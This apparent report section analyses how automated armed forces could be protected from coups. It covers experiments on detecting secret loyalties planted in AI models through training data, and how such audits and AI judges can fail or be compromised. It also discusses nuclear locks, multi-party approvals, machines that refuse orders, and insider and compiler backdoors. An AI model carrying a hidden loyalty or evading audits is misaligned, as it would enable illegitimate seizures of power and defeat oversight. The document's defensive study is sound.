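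An auditor can partly make up for the low percentages at level four by asking repeatedly. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 replies will reveal it at least once about 96% of the time. The auditor must still recognise the true loyalty, because models under this kind of questioning often invent secret loyalties that they do not have. An AI judge flagged 106 replies across the audits, but the researchers accepted only 71 after checking them by hand against the true loyalty, which a real auditor would not know.

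An auditor could also test for one suspected beneficiary at a time. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 40 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical if the lists are at all broad. Beneficiaries are easier to list in an army because few people could profit from a coup, and any list would include the president, the chief of staff and the head of the supplier. The circumstances are harder to guess. A loyalty might be triggered only by a state of emergency or by a phrase in an order that nobody has yet given.

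Checking the training data worked better. The researchers took random samples of 100 conversations from the data and had an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each one was. Its top ratings were often correct:

| Planted examples in the training data | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, so the rates are rough. If each sample contained its expected share of planted examples, between a third and a half of them received the top rating. That is enough for an investigation, because one clear example shows the auditor who benefits and in what circumstances. But if a supplier had planted only one example in 10,000, a random sample of 100 would have about a 1% chance of containing one. The auditor would then need software to read all the data, and the planted examples might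 be disguised. Lamerton and Roger cite research suggesting that attackers can write innocent-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour.

Other research suggests that auditors do better when they can look inside a model. In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data found the aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Anthropic had earlier detected sleeper agents by measuring their internal activity. Lamerton and Roger expect such methods to work better, but did not try them on their models.

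The models tested were small, and a richer attacker might hide a loyalty better. The experiments give some support to Forethought's warning about secret loyalties that are hard to detect. They suggest that a contract that only lets inspectors question the finished product would do little to protect an army from such loyalties. Inspectors need the training data and the model's parameters. Suppliers guard both as trade secrets, and a disloyal inspector could steal or tamper with them.

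### Who audits the auditor

The Soviet Union used several watchers who did not trust one another. Commissars and secret policemen could report each other, but all their reports ultimately went to the same leadership, and nobody below it could check what it did with them. The system gave officers no protection from Stalin, whose police executed 60% of those above the rank of brigadier general in the late 1930s, according to Casey in Democracy Paradox. No coup followed, which Casey credits to the security officers embedded in the army.

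Monitoring the army also failed to protect leaders when the monitors turned against them. The officials who tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, whose service was supposed to detect plots in the army. In China, too, the officers purged since 2023 include Miao Hua, who ran the commissar system.

An automated force could have the same problem in its software. Lamerton and Roger used one company's AI models to check the training data and to judge the replies. If an army did the same with a model from the supplier it was auditing, the supplier could build the same loyalty into the auditor. Using another company's model would help. It would also help to have people check a sample of the auditor's work, since a third of the judge's alarms were false even in a controlled experiment.

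The auditors' employer also decides what counts as disloyalty. Suppose a president plans to stay in office after his term ends. His auditors test the automated brigades in the capital, find that they obey only the commander-in-chief, and pass them, which leaves him with the force he needs. Auditors who worked for parliament or the courts would test what the machines do if the president orders them to close parliament, and might fail the same force. Party control has the same limit. In a one-party state, the auditors who replaced commissars would check whether the machines serve the party leadership, and might report any that put the law first.

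Political pressure can also distort the information that auditors rely on. The article from the Royal Australian Air Force argues that China is turning to AI partly to make up for purging experienced commanders, but that political pressure distorts the data its AI systems need. A unit that expects punishment for a bad report has reason to record a failed test as a success, and a model trained on such records would learn from the same errors that mislead its auditors.

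Democracies have other ways to prevent coups. Casey, following the political scientist Samuel Huntington, thinks the most lasting protection is a political system so widely accepted that officers never consider a coup. Subordinating the army to a ruling party comes second, and dividing it into rival forces third. Soldiers who find a coup unthinkable would refuse to join one even if nobody were watching. Machines would not refuse unless someone built in a comparable limit, so a democracy that automated its army would need auditors more than it does now. It would also have to decide how much they could publish, because foreign enemies could read any public report of a flaw in the machines.

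## Launch codes, two-person rules and machines that refuse orders

The United States began putting locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and at least three coup attempts have taken place near nuclear weapons. But there is no public record of plotters trying to defeat a lock, so the case for applying the same controls to drones and ground robots rests on argument rather than on a known case.

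### American bombs on allied runways

In the 1950s the United States began to place nuclear weapons in Western Europe, for its allies' forces as well as its own. American soldiers formally kept custody of the weapons. Around the end of 1960, members of Congress who oversaw the nuclear programme toured the bases. Accounts differ in the details. In one, the visitors found an allied aircraft ready for take-off, with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was a young sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

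President John F. Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further shipments until officials had begun planning for locks.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

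- stop one deranged person from setting off a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or in battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it by force

Wiesner thought existing precautions already dealt at least partly with the deranged individual. He wrote that nobody could fully protect a seized weapon until engineers found a way to make it destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Stopping soldiers who joined a coup while guarding nuclear weapons would fall under the two hardest aims.

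In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, issued on 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. This was the broadest of five options. Wiesner had estimated that it would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964, but when two NATO allies fought each other in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the weapons still had no locks. According to *When your security is too secure*, a discussion on a cryptography mailing list, resistance to the order was partly political, because senior generals thought it showed that Kennedy distrusted them.

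### How a coded lock works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch inside the weapon that interrupts the circuits needed to arm it until the right code is entered. If headquarters keeps the code, the crew cannot arm the weapon until headquarters sends it. Wiesner noted that the government could release the codes to the officers guarding the weapons if circumstances demanded, which would make the weapons as ready for use as they were without locks.

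Early electromechanical locks took a four-digit code. Someone who tried one of the 10,000 possible codes every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. Later models took six digits and then twelve, and shut down after too many wrong attempts. If a lock allows ten attempts at a six-digit code, a thief has a 0.001% chance of guessing it.

A limit on code attempts is useless if a thief can bypass the switch with a wire. Engineers therefore buried the switch deep in the weapon and later added a protective skin. Breaking through the skin or entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon, which must then go back to the factory.

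A permissive action link (PAL) unlocks a weapon for anyone who enters the right code, whether that person is a president, a traitor or a prisoner held at gunpoint. Plotters can still threaten to use a weapon they cannot arm, since the public may not know that it is locked. A PAL also doesn't help a government that needs a weapon but has lost contact with the people who hold the codes.

### Two officers and eight zeros

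Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Both people must be qualified, so that each would notice if the other did something wrong. Hardware can enforce part of this. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes locks that need two different codes, entered at or nearly at the same time. In the launch centres for America's Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the keyholes are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a command from a second centre.

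Rules that rely on people watching each other are easier to break. Bruce Blair (2015), a launch officer before he became a researcher on nuclear command, writes that Minuteman crews had always slept on duty, leaving one officer awake and unobserved, and that the US Air Force tolerated it.

Minuteman crews had to unlock their missiles with an eight-digit code before launch. Blair also made the more famous claim that until 1977 this code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military replied to Congress that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

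The documents favour Blair's account. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches will stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That could mean a resting position from which the crew would dial in a real code, but the launch checklist had no step for entering one, whereas the 1978 checklist did. An official history from 1977 also describes a plan to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order, so that one officer could safely sleep. This plan would have been unnecessary if the code had already been kept elsewhere.

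Eight zeros alone could not have set off America's nuclear weapons, contrary to the popular version of the story. Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair's code controlled the launch of the missile and was separate from any PAL inside the warhead. In *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), the US Department of Defense had put off a decision on fitting these missiles with PALs pending a feasibility report. With the code at zero, a launch still needed officers to turn their keys, but nobody outside the launch centres had to agree, as they would have with a secret code. The commanders responsible for the missiles worried more that a lock might prevent a wartime launch than that someone might launch without permission.

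### Three coups near nuclear weapons

**Algiers, 1961.** On the night of 21 April, French officers who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. France had a nuclear device at its test site at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, and exploded it on 25 April as the coup was collapsing. The historical evidence supports the view that the coup hurried a test France had scheduled well before. The French scholar Bruno Tertrais argues this in a study that Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) introduced to English-speaking readers. According to Jadaliyya, he finds that the team at Reggane went ahead in poor weather and was unsure it had had enough time to prepare. Bellovin makes a stronger claim, that the test was a way to destroy the bomb before the rebel generals could get it. Cockpit DZ, a minor Algerian website, quotes the physicist Yves Rocard as saying that the purpose was to rid the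 site of any atomic bomb. It is unclear whether the generals ever meant to take the device.

When Soviet officials isolated Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in August 1991, they also cut off the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* reported a claim that the plotters had held the release codes for 76 hours. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (1991) during the crisis that the coup had put the highly centralised and automated command system at risk.

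The rules should have prevented misuse, but one of the three people who had to authorise a nuclear strike, the defence minister Dmitry Yazov, was one of the coup plotters. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported a month later that the president and the chief of the general staff also had to authorise a strike, except in retaliation. Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, called Soviet safeguards much stricter than those of any other nuclear power. After interviewing officers, however, the prosecutor Valentin Stepankov concluded that the nuclear briefcase was not essential and that the top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces, The Moscow Times reports.

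The generals' choices may have mattered more than the codes. The historian R. W. Johnson wrote that Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, agreed with the heads of the navy and air force to disobey any launch order from the plotters. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from a blog, Vukutu, that quotes Johnson's account. There is no public sign that the plotters wanted to launch anything.

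Independent analysts estimated that the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey in 2016, when part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled rebel fighter jets. The authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander and cut off its mains electricity for about a week, so the Americans had to use generators. Nobody appears to have tried to take the bombs, which were in underground vaults under American guard. A later report that the United States had moved them to Romania was never confirmed, and Romania denied it.

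Incirlik is the closest of the three cases to the danger that worried Kennedy, an ally's officers turning against their government at a base with American weapons. The locks would have given the Americans time if rebels had stormed the vaults. But the plotters did not need nuclear weapons. They used ordinary jets and tankers, which had no such locks. In an automated force, robots and drones would take the place of the jets, so a government worried about coups would have to lock its ordinary weapons too.

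### Orders that a machine can check

Machines that already check the signature on their software could also check the signature on every order. Each order would specify which machines it covers, what they may do, where and until when. A serial number would keep an intruder from resending a recorded copy of a genuine order. A machine would ignore any order with a false signature, a used serial number or a task outside the limits.

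Expiry dates limit how long a stolen permission can be used. If a brigade's permission expires at noon each day, a thief can use it for 12 hours on average, but plotters who cut the link that renews it also wait only 12 hours on average for the brigade to stop. An hourly permission reduces both figures to 30 minutes. This protects well against theft but makes the palace guard very easy to disarm, so the guard might need longer permissions than units outside the city.

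A robot can also check its position and refuse to leave its assigned area. The Saudi government achieved something similar by stationing its army near the borders. Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam or fake, though, so the robot would need other ways to work out where it is.

Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This limit is harder to enforce than a limit on location, because a robot can measure its own position but can't easily detect how many other robots have received the same order. The army could divide the machines into groups of 50, each accepting only its own commander's signature. Whoever assigns commanders to groups would then have to be trustworthy.

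### Three approvals out of five

Under *k*-of-*n* approval, an order takes effect only if at least *k* of *n* designated people approve it. In the simplest version, each machine checks for *k* separate signatures.

Alternatively, engineers can split one key into pieces. Suppose the key is the number 7, and they draw a line that starts at height 7 and rises by 3 with each step. The first holder learns that the height is 10 after one step, the second that it is 13 after two, and the third that it is 16 after three. Any two of them can work out the line and follow it back to 7. One alone knows a single point, and a line through it could start at any height. To require three approvals, the engineers would use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and a special kind of arithmetic. But someone who has put the pieces together once has the whole key, so separate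 signatures are better for orders that the army gives often.

Suppose that a plotter can suborn each of *n* holders with probability *p*, independently of the others. His chance of getting at least *k* approvals is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × *pⁱ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With five holders at 10% each and three approvals needed, this comes to 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%. The same formula gives the chance that a legitimate order goes through if each holder is reachable 95% of the time.

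| Approvals needed out of five | A plot gets through | A legitimate order gets through | Holders a plotter must arrest to block every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | almost 100% | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1% | almost 100% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.86% | 99.9% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.046% | 97.7% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 77% | 1 |

Requiring three of five approvals instead of one makes a plot almost 50 times less likely to get through and barely reduces how often the force can be used in ordinary times, but requiring all five leaves it unusable nearly a quarter of the time.

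During a coup, plotters may cut telephones and block roads. If each holder is then reachable only 60% of the time, a rule requiring three of five holders can be met 68% of the time, and a rule requiring all five only 8%. The holders may also all depend on one network or live in one compound, so a single common-cause failure could cut off all of them.

The biggest weakness is the choice of holders. Suppose one person appoints all five, there is a 10% chance that he is planning a coup himself, and in that case he picks people who will approve whatever he wants. A plot then gets through 10.8% of the time with three approvals and 10% with five, so adding approvals hardly helps. If a president planning a self-coup appoints only some of the holders, and each of the others would give in with probability 10%, his chances under the three-approval rule are:

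| Holders the president appoints | Chance that his order gets through |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% |
| 1 | 5.2% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

Parliament, the courts and the opposition could appoint the rest, and the law could keep the president from dismissing them. Some rulers would want the opposite. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a nuclear-armed regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could control them.

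### Where nuclear weapons are a poor guide

Nuclear weapons are few, and no country has used one in war since 1945. Requests to unlock one are so rare in peacetime that a senior official can consider each of them. Drones are in use all day. If Ukraine had flown one mission with each of the roughly two million drones it produced in 2024, it would have flown about 5,500 a day. If each mission needed approval from three of five holders, each holder would have to approve one every 26 seconds, day and night, and would soon approve everything without reading it.

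Approvals would therefore have to cover whole operations, such as a brigade's missions along one stretch of the front for a week. Designers could reserve the full procedure for rare acts that matter in a coup, such as sending armed machines into the capital or changing whose orders they obey. The designers would have to foresee these acts, and plotters would look for one they had missed.

Constant use also creates pressure to leave the locks open. A crew whose drones are grounded by a late approval will ask for standing permission. If missile crews who were never going to launch in peacetime had a launch code of eight zeros, a drone unit that fights every night would probably want something similar.

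Drones also receive frequent software updates, and an update could remove a drone's signature check, whereas the protection inside a nuclear weapon is hardware that few people ever touch. Engineers could put the check on a separate chip that updates cannot alter, but then nobody could fix its flaws without replacing the chip. Otherwise the check is only as secure as the rule that two people must approve each change to the code. A government can accept a warhead that ruins itself when someone tampers with it, but the same design would protect a drone less well, because a plotter with a workshop could fit new electronics to a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

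### Captured code holders and the off-switch

Plotters often capture the ruler, and if he is the only code holder, they also gain control of his automated force. Designers could give him a duress code that appears to work but raises an alarm or locks the machines. Some nuclear locks accept a training code, which gives a realistic response during exercises without arming the weapon. But captors who know duress codes exist can threaten to punish him if the machines don't move. They might also have bribed an aide to tell them which code is real.

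Spreading the approvals among several people in different places is safer. If an order needs approval from *k* of *n* holders, a plotter must get *k* of them to approve to use the force, and must stop *n* − *k* + 1 from approving to paralyse it. Under a three-of-five rule, both numbers are three. Letting deputies replace missing holders makes arrests less effective, but whoever can declare a holder missing can then bring in a deputy of his own choosing.

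How easy it should be to stop the machines depends on what they are doing. It helps if any one of the five holders can stop robots that are driving towards parliament, but if one holder could also shut down the robots guarding it, a single traitor could leave it undefended. The government could therefore let one holder cancel an order to leave base, but require three to shut down a guard already in position. A plotter would then do best to get his own machines into position before anyone cancelled the order, because they would be as hard to shut down as the guards.

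The nuclear test in Algeria suggests one more precaution. A government that cannot keep its machines out of plotters' hands may want to disable them. A loyal commander could destroy the keys stored in his robots, which would then accept no orders until engineers reset them. But if one person could do this alone, an officer could also disarm the whole garrison on the morning of his coup.

### The case for a machine that refuses

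Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds, and an automated force loses that protection unless its machines can refuse too. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) argues from the law of war that future military AI should reject some human orders. An American soldier may disobey an order only if it is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires that orders respect human dignity and serve the purposes of the service. For machines, Grimal and Pollard propose a test in several stages, each decided by a separate system. The machine would keep checking the target and whether the likely harm was proportionate, and would look for signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. They also apply the test to an order to launch nuclear weapons.

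They compare this to the system that lowers an aircraft's nose when a pilot is about to stall, but they also mention that authorities grounded the entire Boeing 737 Max fleet after such a system malfunctioned.

In a coup, refusal by machines could be more powerful than refusal by soldiers. Syria's defectors mostly acted alone, but machines with the same software would refuse an order together, as the Egyptian army did in 2011. However, an argument or flaw that overcame the refusal rule in one machine would probably overcome it in all of them.

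Machines that can refuse orders would also cause problems for a loyal army. If they wrongly rejected one lawful order in 100, a force that ran 240 robot missions a day, as Ukraine did in early 2026, would have two or three wrong refusals a day. Commanders would demand a way to override refusals, and plotters could use it too. Robots might also refuse a loyal commander's order to fire on plotters who had surrounded themselves with civilians.

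The army first has to want machines that refuse orders. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development.

### Holland Michel's objection

In the 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel accepts that ordinary software already refuses some requests. A chatbot will decline to count to a million or to explain how to make mustard gas. Amnesty International has objected that autonomous weapons cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that they would be less troubling if they could.

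Arthur Holland Michel worries about the person who gave the order. If a machine stops a commander from committing a crime, the commander appears to have complied with the law but has not chosen to follow it. In Holland Michel's view, he has neither obeyed the law nor broken it. The more closely designers tie refusal to legal rules, the less room he has to comply by his own decision. This matters because many people think lawful use of autonomous weapons requires a responsible human.

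Holland Michel concedes that the practical results may be the same as those of deliberate obedience. This matters for coups because if robots refuse to storm parliament, its members are safe whether or not the colonel who ordered it has changed his mind. Courts could still punish him for giving the order, as they can punish a plotter whose soldiers refuse.

His argument is stronger over a longer period. Officers who expect the machines to catch every unlawful order may stop checking whether orders are lawful and send whatever the machines accept. If plotters then disabled the refusal rule, the officers would be out of practice at refusing. Soldiers can also see when another soldier refuses, and that can persuade them to refuse too. A machine that does not move might look broken, so designers would have to make it announce its refusal to other units and to parliament.

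### Whose orders are lawful?

Refusal is easiest to justify when an order is obviously illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners, but coup plotters usually claim to be acting lawfully. On 19 August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, announced that he was taking over as acting president because Gorbachev was too ill to govern. The constitution allowed this if the president could not carry out his duties. A machine programmed to obey the president would have had to judge whether Gorbachev was really ill while the plotters kept him from telling anyone he was well. In 2020 President Keïta of Mali resigned on television after soldiers detained him, and a machine that accepted the resignation as valid would have stopped obeying him.

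Any general rule for disputed cases gives plotters an opening:

| Rule for the machines | How plotters could exploit it |
|---|---|
| Obey whoever holds the office | Force the ruler to resign and install a successor |
| Obey the courts | Put pressure on the judges |
| Refuse everyone while the law is in dispute | Start a dispute, then use human troops |
| Let officers override a refusal | Recruit the officers |

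Courts are the obvious choice to settle disputes over orders, but in one of Forethought's scenarios a president pressures judges into letting him automate the government with loyal AI systems. Courts also take days or weeks to rule, and plotters could give the machines a forged judgment unless judges signed their rulings with their own cryptographic keys.

Narrow prohibitions avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on who is giving the order. An army could program its robots never to enter parliament or detain its members, whether the order came from the president, a general or an impostor. The robots could apply this rule using a map and a list of names, without having to interpret the constitution. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, such as a mob breaking into the building, and parliamentary leaders from more than one party would be the natural people to grant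 it. Plotters could still use the robots to seize a broadcaster, so the list of protected places and people would have to extend beyond parliament, and someone would have to keep it up to date.

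## Vetting and restraining the engineers

The engineers who maintain an automated army or police force hold the position that palace guards once held, because anyone who can repair the ruler's protection can also turn it off. For example, if robots are programmed never to enter parliament, an engineer who can update their maps could delete parliament from them. The evidence about engineers comes from nuclear forces, companies and an intelligence agency, so applying it to coups is an inference.

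### How engineers differ from palace guards

General Tchiani needed armed men around President Bazoum on the day of the coup, but an engineer can install a change that takes effect two months later, when the engineer may be in another country.

The ruler's own officers recruit, pay and house the hundreds of men in a palace guard. Perhaps a few dozen people understand the software of a robot brigade in detail, and many of them would be civilians who work for the supplier, so the army may know little about them. The army can train a new guardsman in months, but a new engineer may need years to learn a complicated system. A ruler who dismisses the old engineers may be left with machines that nobody can repair.

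An engineer is less dangerous than a guard commander in one respect. Unless he only wants to paralyse the force, he needs an officer or politician to lead the coup, which adds people who might reveal the plot. Singh found that coups led from higher ranks succeed more often, and few generals would follow a programmer who announced a coup on television. The head of the supplier is an exception, since he may be a public figure and can give the engineers orders.

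### What insiders have done

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of secret files. He had worked as a system administrator, a job that gives one person wide access to other people's data. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that administrators would have to work under a two-person rule. That August he said he planned to cut the agency's roughly 1,000 administrators by 90% and automate much of their work. In December The New York Times reported that investigators might never learn everything Snowden had taken, partly because his office in Hawaii lacked the agency's newer monitoring software.

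Davis Lu, a software developer at the American manufacturer Eaton, wanted to be hard to fire, so he planted code that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. When Eaton disabled it in September 2019, thousands of employees lost access to their systems. A jury convicted him in 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Lu's code worked like an officer's threat to strike first if the ruler purges him, except that it was secret and needed no accomplices. An army that wants to dismiss an engineer should therefore review his past code changes before he learns of the decision.

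### Screening and watching people

The United States has vetted people for comparable jobs since the early 1960s. Its Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons and, as ClearanceJobs (2025) explains, with the systems that command them. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes two stages. Before a candidate starts, investigators check his background, officials review his medical and psychological record, and a certifying officer interviews him. His superiors then evaluate him for as long as he holds the job, and can suspend or remove him. Removal does not count as a punishment, and the program encourages people to step aside if stress or illness affects their judgement.

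The program distinguishes people with technical knowledge of the weapons from those who only have access to them, such as guards. Most maintainers of an automated force would belong to the first group.

Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the number of people certified and removed each year:

| Year | Certified | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
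| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

By the end of 2016, only 10,603 people held certificates, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), and another 36,464 air force security troops were in a separate scheme. Abrams attributes the fall in the removal rate during the 1980s mainly to drug testing. Drug abuse accounted for 30% of the roughly 66,000 removals between 1975 and 1990, and unreliable mental, physical or character traits for 20%. The other grounds were courts martial or similar misconduct, poor attitude, alcohol and negligence.

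Disloyalty is not on that list. The program mostly finds people who are unstable or careless, and a sober, conscientious plotter would probably stay certified. GAO's later report includes unexplained wealth and security violations among the grounds, which might expose an engineer who takes bribes but not one who believes in the coup.

The program has also missed unstable people. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a certified technician on a submarine with nuclear missiles, shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. Other sailors knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about killing, but nobody told his superiors. A Pentagon official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to a problem. The earlier calculations of a plot's secrecy assumed that each person who knew of it had a 5% chance of reporting it. Given the sailors'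 silence about Drizpaul, engineers might well not report a popular colleague's vague remarks.

By 1991 the rules described the program as a peacetime measure that might be impractical in war, so unscreened people could end up handling nuclear weapons in a crisis. If an army likewise relaxed its vetting of engineers in an emergency, it would do so when a coup may be more likely.

Vetting also takes time from other work. Reviews in 2014 found that the program was too complicated and that frequent inspections had left nuclear units more focused on passing inspections than on whether their people were reliable. If an automated force removed 3% to 5% of its 40 key engineers each year, it would lose one or two people it could not easily replace.

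### Checking each other's changes

Other controls limit what any one engineer can do. Under separation of duties, one team writes the software, another tests it and a third holds the signing key. On the first team, a second engineer has to approve each change.

The protection depends on who chooses that second engineer. Suppose a plotter has 20 colleagues, two of whom would help him. If he picks his own reviewer, he will pick an accomplice. The table gives the chance that his change gets through under three rules, assuming honest reviewers make mistakes independently.

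| Who reviews the change | Honest reviewers catch half of such changes | Honest reviewers catch nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague whom the author picks | 100% | 100% |
| One colleague picked at random | 55% | 19% |
| Two colleagues picked at random | 30% | 3.2% |

Two randomly chosen reviewers are both accomplices only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the remaining risk comes from honest reviewers who miss a malicious change because it is well hidden or because they have 50 others to read that day. Giving reviewers more time may therefore protect an army more than adding a third reviewer.

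Strict rules are easier to accept for updates than for a palace guard's orders, because the machines usually keep running the old version if a reviewer wrongly blocks an update. The main exception is an urgent repair, which engineers will ask to install without review.

Logs help catch what reviewers miss, provided that each entry goes immediately to a computer that the system administrators do not control. The administrators can still stop sending entries, but the resulting gap is a warning.

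### Why reading the code is not enough

Reviewers read source code, the text that programmers write. Machines run a translation of it, which a program called a compiler produces. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a dishonest compiler can defeat even a perfect reader. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, did it in three steps:

1. He altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed.
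2. He made a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler translated its own source, it put both alterations into the new compiler.
3. He translated the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both alterations from the source.

After that, the source of both programs was clean, but every new compiler still contained the trick, and so did every login program it translated. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had read about the idea in an Air Force critique of an earlier system's security. According to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025), Paul Karger and Roger Schell had explored it briefly before him.

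In an automated force, an engineer who maintained only the compiler could disable the software that checks whose orders are valid, even if reviewers had approved every line of that software's source code.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test that uses a second compiler from another maker. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source, the final product should match it exactly. A hidden trick would show up as a difference, unless the second compiler contained the same one. The test does not show whether the source itself is safe, so people still have to read it.

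Comparing independent builds of a program can reveal tampering only if the same source code always produces exactly the same program. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) describes how volunteers made much of the Debian operating system reproducible, so that independent builders can each compile the source and compare results. Bitcoin's developers had done the same for their main program in 2011 so that nobody could slip in code to steal users' money. An army could have its own staff, the supplier and a parliamentary office each build every update, and have the machines accept it only if all three signed the same result.

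Rebuilding the software elsewhere from its original source would have exposed the attack on SolarWinds, an American company, because the two versions would not have matched. In 2020 investigators found that intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, had altered the company's software while its computers were building it. SolarWinds signed the altered version as usual, and about 18,000 customers installed it.

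Rebuilding helps less against an insider whose changes go through the normal process. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ, a small program that many Linux systems use to compress data, and then hid a back door in it. The controls failed to catch it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer outside the project, found the back door in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking half a second longer than they should. Most systems had not yet installed the affected version.

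AI models are much harder to check by rebuilding. Companies train large models on thousands of chips, where tiny differences in the calculations change the result, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training. Forethought suggests taking a fingerprint of the model immediately after training and keeping copies in several safe places. Inspectors could then tell whether anyone had altered the model later, but they would have to audit the model and its data to find a loyalty built in during training.

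### What AI companies say about their own insiders

Davidson and his colleagues consider the senior executives of AI companies the most serious insider threat, because they can demand access that others are denied. A chief executive might ask for an unmonitored model without safeguards, arguing that it would make him more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. The researchers want controls that work even against the most senior people, including a requirement that several people approve any use of such a model. They also want a designated team to try to plant a secret loyalty in a model, to test whether anyone notices. They acknowledge that some of these measures could slow the company's work or create legal risks.

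In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) write that governance of the AI systems companies use only internally "appears absent". They propose that companies give employees access according to need, set up a board to oversee internal use, and have a separate team enforce the rules. They acknowledge that outsiders know little about what companies do internally.

Since then, the companies' statements have concerned employees more than leaders. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for a new model, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's parameters. The same month it amended its safety policy so that this level of security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted knowledge of new models to the staff working on them and kept some of its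 technology on computers without an internet connection. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of keeping central records of its important development work and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders.

In January 2026, Anthropic published the clearest of these statements about a company's own leadership, a constitution that tells its model Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks. But Anthropic also writes the constitution and trains the model. If an executive wanted the rule removed, the main obstacles would be the employees who do that work and the board's ability to find out.

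### Choosing engineers for loyalty

A ruler who chooses engineers for loyalty, as he might choose officers, has fewer skilled people to pick from. Abrams reports that the Soviet Union chose its nuclear personnel from intelligent recruits with politically "sound" backgrounds, and that Russians, barely half of the population, held most of the sensitive posts. The Soviet Union could still find enough skilled people among its nearly 290 million, but most rulers who fear coups have far smaller populations.

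Suppose a ruler needs 20 engineers, and his country has 1,000 who could do the work, with skill that follows a bell curve. The best 20 are on average better than about 99% of the others. If he considers only the 50 who belong to his group, the best 20 of those are on average better than only about 83%.

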